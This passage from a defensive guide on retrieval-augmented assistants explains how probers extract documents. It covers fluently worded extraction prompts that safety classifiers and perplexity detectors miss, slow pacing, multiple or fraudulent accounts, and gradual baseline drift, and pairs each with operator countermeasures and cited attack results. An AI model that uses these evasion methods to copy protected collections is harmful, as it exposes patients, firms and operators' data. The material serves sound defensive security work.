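| Changes gradually | Comparison with the user's own past | Distance from a fixed baseline | A slow start |

### Ordinary wording

Filters that judge a query's intent miss most probes written as natural questions, as the benchmark's results for IKEA showed. Some filters also miss explicit extraction commands when the prober words them carefully. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) built SECRET, an attack that asks the model to repeat the retrieved text but phrases the request like an everyday task. They ran it on 1,000 medical conversations, with ten returned per query, and each model was instructed not to disclose the text.

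| Model | Share copied after 100 queries | Share copied after 300 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% |

These models are old, and newer ones may resist better. He and colleagues also ran two detectors over the questions and answers. One was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the other measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Neither flagged any of SECRET's queries. The queries were fluent, so their perplexity was normal, and they contained nothing that a safety classifier would recognise as harmful.

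A third detector, DataSentinel, looks for malicious instructions. It caught the versions of SECRET written for two of the models and missed those written for the other two. It also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex but harmless prompts, so operators could not use it to raise alerts.

A safety classifier can weaken SNAPRAG, a more recent attack, without stopping it. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) protected five test systems, each holding 1,000 passages, with Llama Guard 3, which checked each prompt before the model answered and each answer before the user saw it. On the system built from Wikipedia, the classifier blocked 816 of 2,000 queries (40.8%), and the attack recovered 50.7% of the passages, compared with 68.5% without the classifier. On a system holding scientific papers, the classifier blocked only 1.2% of queries and the attack recovered 96.3% of the passages.

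The classifier seems to have reacted to the subject of the passages. It labelled about half of its blocks on the Wikipedia system "hate", probably because the passages covered wars and persecuted groups, and the classifier read them together with the question. On a medical system, about 80% of its unsafe verdicts were for "specialised advice". An honest user asking about the same passages might also be blocked.

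Neither paper tested a detector that follows a user's retrievals over time. The operator of the Wikipedia system could have caught SNAPRAG by counting blocked queries, since few honest users would continue after 816 refusals. SECRET would also have been obvious from the retrieval log. Against DeepSeek-V3, it copied 494 documents in 300 queries, so one user had retrieved at least 49% of the collection.

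As the benchmark showed, a prober who drops the command loses most of the exact text. Coşğun and colleagues confirmed this by running RAGCrawler against their five systems without the classifier. It reached 38% to 84% of each collection, but its answers reproduced at most 1% of the passages in close to their original wording.

Yao and colleagues tested how useful such a copy is by building rival assistants from the answers. Those built from the answers RAGCrawler gathered could answer 38% to 53% of a set of test questions. One built from the answers IKEA gathered about scientific papers could answer fewer than 2%, although IKEA had covered 51% of that collection. Coverage can therefore overstate the loss when a prober asks ordinary questions.

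### Slow pacing

RAGCrawler needed between 568 and 4,040 queries to reach 70% of its four test collections. The time this takes depends on the pace and on the number of accounts:

| Pace | Shortest sweep (568 queries) | Longest sweep (4,040 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 50 queries a day | 12 days | 81 days |
| One account, 12 queries a day | 48 days | 337 days |
| Ten accounts, 50 queries a day each | 2 days | 9 days |
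| Ten accounts, 12 queries a day each | 5 days | 34 days |

In the alert-budget example, an ordinary user made twelve queries a day. The figures for ten accounts assume that one program directs all of them, so no account repeats another's question.

At 12 queries a day, the shortest sweep would retrieve about 15 new documents a day. An ordinary new employee might retrieve twice as many, so no sensible daily limit would catch it.

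These collections held only 1,000 documents each, and larger ones take longer to cover. At ten documents per query, a prober would need at least 7,000 queries to cover 70% of 100,000 documents, and more in practice because some documents come back more than once. Even 7,000 queries would take 140 days at 50 a day, or 584 days at 12 a day.

Repeats also become more common as a sweep goes on. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) reports six runs of 2,500 queries against collections that combine text and images. The first 500 queries in each run reached between 273 and 356 new items, and the last 500 reached between 50 and 131. The paper concludes that this decline makes a limit on queries more useful. That is true against a prober who wants the whole collection, but one who needs only a third of it can stop before new items become scarce, so the limit has to be tight from the beginning.

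Slow pacing cannot hide the total number of documents a prober retrieves. An operator can set a monthly limit on how many documents each user retrieves for the first time, and keep each user's list of retrieved documents for a year or more. The list records what somebody has read, so it needs the same protection as the rest of the log.

If each account may retrieve *L* new documents a month, a prober with *a* accounts who wants a share *s* of a collection of *N* documents needs at least

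$$\frac{sN}{aL}$$

monthly allowances. Take the legal database with 10,000 documents, and suppose that *L* is 500. One account would need ten allowances to copy half of it. The prober could use the first immediately, so this would take at least nine months.

The tax lawyer from the earlier example would barely notice such a limit. At 240 queries a month, the lawyer would retrieve about 496 new documents in the first month and about four in the second, because the first month's queries would already have retrieved nearly everything on tax. The operator could reduce the allowance to 100 new documents a month after the first month. A single prober would then need almost four years to copy half the database.

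Some honest users would suffer, such as a researcher who starts a new subject every few weeks. They would need a way to ask for more, and a person would have to decide on each request.

### Many accounts

A prober with ten new accounts could retrieve 500 documents from each in the first month, enough to copy half the legal database before the lower limit applied to any of them. This is the most serious weakness of any per-user count. Outsiders can exploit it much more easily than employees because they can sign up again, while an employee normally has one account and would need colleagues' help or passwords to use more.

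AI companies have faced this problem on a much larger scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and some firms do it to rivals' models without permission. These firms want a model's abilities rather than documents, but they too must send a huge number of queries without drawing attention to any one account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, slightly more than RAGCrawler needed to reach 70% of two of its collections. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Accounts in one campaign shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and sent requests at coordinated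 times.

According to the same report, resellers hide the copying by running networks of accounts and mixing it with requests from unrelated customers. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

This replacement also happened with whole groups of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who ran it. Anthropic identified and banned the group, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

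In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that new methods had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three kinds of measure behind this figure: restrictions on moving Claude's written reasoning between accounts, classifiers that recognise attempts to extract it, and faster action against linked accounts, sometimes within two hours. The figure doesn't show how much linking accounts contributed on its own.

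*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes a coordinated attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The attempt had begun by early July.

These reports are good evidence that a company can link thousands of accounts, including some that try to look separate, but weaker evidence that it can detect probers who work slowly. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, far more than a person would type. Ten accounts that each ask a legal database a dozen questions a day would leave much less activity to link. The companies also can't report the campaigns they missed.

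A RAG operator has one clue that the model companies lack, because its retrieval log lists exactly which documents each account received. Suppose ten tax lawyers each retrieve 4.9% of a legal database. Together they cover at most 5%, because only 5% of the documents are about tax. If ten accounts instead divide up the database and each retrieves a different 4.9%, they cover 49%, nearly ten times as much, even though each account looks normal on its own.

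However, low overlap is a poor way to find linked accounts, because people in different jobs read different documents. Among 5,000 users there are about 12.5 million pairs, many of which will have almost no overlap. It is better to look first for accounts that share a payment card, a device or an unusual rhythm of activity, and then calculate their combined coverage.

Even then, the operator should compare the result with those of firms of about the same size, because a law firm with ten specialists in ten subjects will also share one payment method and one office network, and might cover about half the database. The prober can deliberately make the accounts' retrievals overlap, but if half of what each account retrieves duplicates what the others have, the prober has to retrieve twice as much to copy the same amount.

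Setting limits for each paying customer, rather than each login, removes the advantage of adding users to one contract. Free trials should have a very small allowance, since they cost the prober almost nothing. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, which makes failed attempts more expensive.

A prober can also hide a targeted probe by splitting it across many accounts. With ten accounts, each would ask only about three of the Interrogation Attack's 30 or so questions. To catch this, the operator needs to count retrievals of each sensitive document across all accounts.

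### Keeping to the role's usual topics

A prober who retrieves only what colleagues retrieve will never trigger a role profile, but many probers want material their colleagues don't retrieve. If the payroll clerk in the earlier example wants to read about disciplinary investigations, the clerk can't do so by asking only payroll questions.

To dilute six unusual queries to the role's normal 1%, the clerk would have to make 600 queries in total, which is ten months of normal use. Making them all in one month would be ten times the clerk's usual volume, and volume is the easiest signal to detect.

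The operator can make dilution less useful by also counting the distinct investigation files each person has retrieved over a long period, because extra payroll questions don't reduce that number.

Probers are harder to detect when their own job covers the material. For the doctor who looks up a neighbour's medical history, only the work-reason check is likely to help. A sales manager who plans to join a competitor may want the customer records that sales managers read every day. The operator can then measure coverage within the topic, because someone who handles 40 customers has little reason to retrieve the records of 900.

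An intruder in a stolen account can either stay within the topics of the account owner's job and accept whatever they contain, or search outside them and risk an alert. Intruders who can choose which account to steal will prefer one with broad duties, such as that of a senior manager or a senior manager's assistant. Role profiles protect these accounts least, so it makes sense to require stronger authentication for them.

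### Gradual change

Comparing users with their own past behavior works well for detecting sudden changes, but the baseline usually changes over time. If it is an average of recent weeks, a user's behavior last month becomes part of what counts as normal this month.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a user retrieves more than twice as many new documents in a week as their weekly average over the previous eight weeks. A user who starts at 30 a week and increases this by 10% every week never exceeds about 1.5 times the average, so the alarm never goes off. By the 27th week, the user is retrieving about 358 new documents a week, 12 times the original number, and has retrieved about 3,600 in all.

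A fixed reference prevents this. If the operator also sets a ceiling of 90 documents a week, three times the starting level, the same user exceeds it in the 13th week, after taking about 740 documents. The cumulative sum described in the section on sweeps gives the same protection, as long as its reference value doesn't follow the user's recent behaviour.

Honest users may show the same steady rise, for example after a promotion or as they learn to rely on the assistant. The operator can let the short-term baseline move, because it is useful for spotting a stolen password, and change the fixed reference only for a recorded reason, such as a new role. The record should also name who approved the change. Comparing users with colleagues helps too, because one person's increase is weak evidence of probing when the whole department is using the assistant more.

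A prober can also influence a group's baseline. In a role with only four people, one person's steadily growing use raises the group's average considerably. The median would be more reliable here because one extreme member can't move it far.

Even with a fixed weekly ceiling, a user can retrieve much of a collection over time. At 90 new documents a week, a user retrieves 4,680 in a year, nearly half of a collection of 10,000. A weekly ceiling therefore needs to be combined with a yearly limit well below 52 times the weekly one.

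### When a prober looks exactly like an ordinary user

Taken together, these methods suggest a general objection to the whole approach. A patient prober could imitate an ordinary user so well that no detector could tell them apart. As a claim about the log, this is correct, and a short calculation shows why. A detector is a rule that picks out certain records as suspicious. Let *r* be the share of probers whose records it picks out, and *f* the share of honest users. If *D* is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of producing any given set of records, then

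$$r\le f+D$$

A prober who imitates honest users perfectly produces every kind of record as often as they do, so *D* is 0 and the detector flags probers no more often than anyone else. If the imitation is slightly imperfect and *D* is 5%, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 5.1% of probers. A more sophisticated model trained on the same records would have the same limit.

However, a prober who imitates an ordinary user perfectly can retrieve only as much as an ordinary user. One who behaves just like the tax lawyer will collect about 500 documents on tax and then find almost nothing new. To copy the other 19 subjects, the prober would have to buy 19 more accounts or change specialty every month, which no real lawyer does.

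Detection can limit the rate of loss even when it cannot identify the prober, because a prober must stay below the detection thresholds for the entire sweep to avoid attention. If the threshold is 1,000 new documents per person per year, an undetected prober with one account can take at most 1,000 a year. Halving the threshold halves the possible loss, but more honest users will then exceed it.

The calculation also covers only the data available to the detector. If the operator adds information about payments, devices or assigned cases, the prober has to imitate ordinary users in those respects too, and *D* may rise. Even a perfect imitator will sometimes trigger an alarm, as often as an honest user does. An investigator will then look for the work that the retrievals supported, which the prober may be unable to show.

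Slowing the loss helps some operators more than others. If copying a publisher's market prices takes nine months, the finished copy is largely out of date. Medical records stay sensitive for a patient's whole life, so a hospital gains time to catch the prober but little else. Rate limits also do nothing against a targeted probe, which may need only one question.

### Protecting the most sensitive documents separately

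Suppose 50 of a hospital's 10,000 documents would do serious harm if they leaked. A limit of 100 new documents a month would let one user retrieve all 50 in the first month, so these documents need controls that work on the first retrieval.

The strongest measure is to leave sensitive documents out of the general assistant. They can go into a separate store with its own login and a short list of authorised people. Anyone not on the list then can't retrieve them through the assistant, however ordinary their questions look and however long they wait.

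With so few documents, the operator can also review every retrieval. If authorised staff open these documents twice a day in total, a reviewer can check both retrievals against the day's work, and the detector needs no threshold. A reviewer could not do this for all 60,000 daily queries in the earlier example.

Separation makes the assistant less useful to people who work with the sensitive documents, because they have to search in two places. It also requires someone to know which documents are the most sensitive. A list of planned redundancies may be in the separate store while a draft remains in a meeting folder, or in an email that quotes half the names. Before relying on the separate store, the operator should compare the embeddings of the sensitive documents with those of everything left in the general collection, and have someone read the closest matches.
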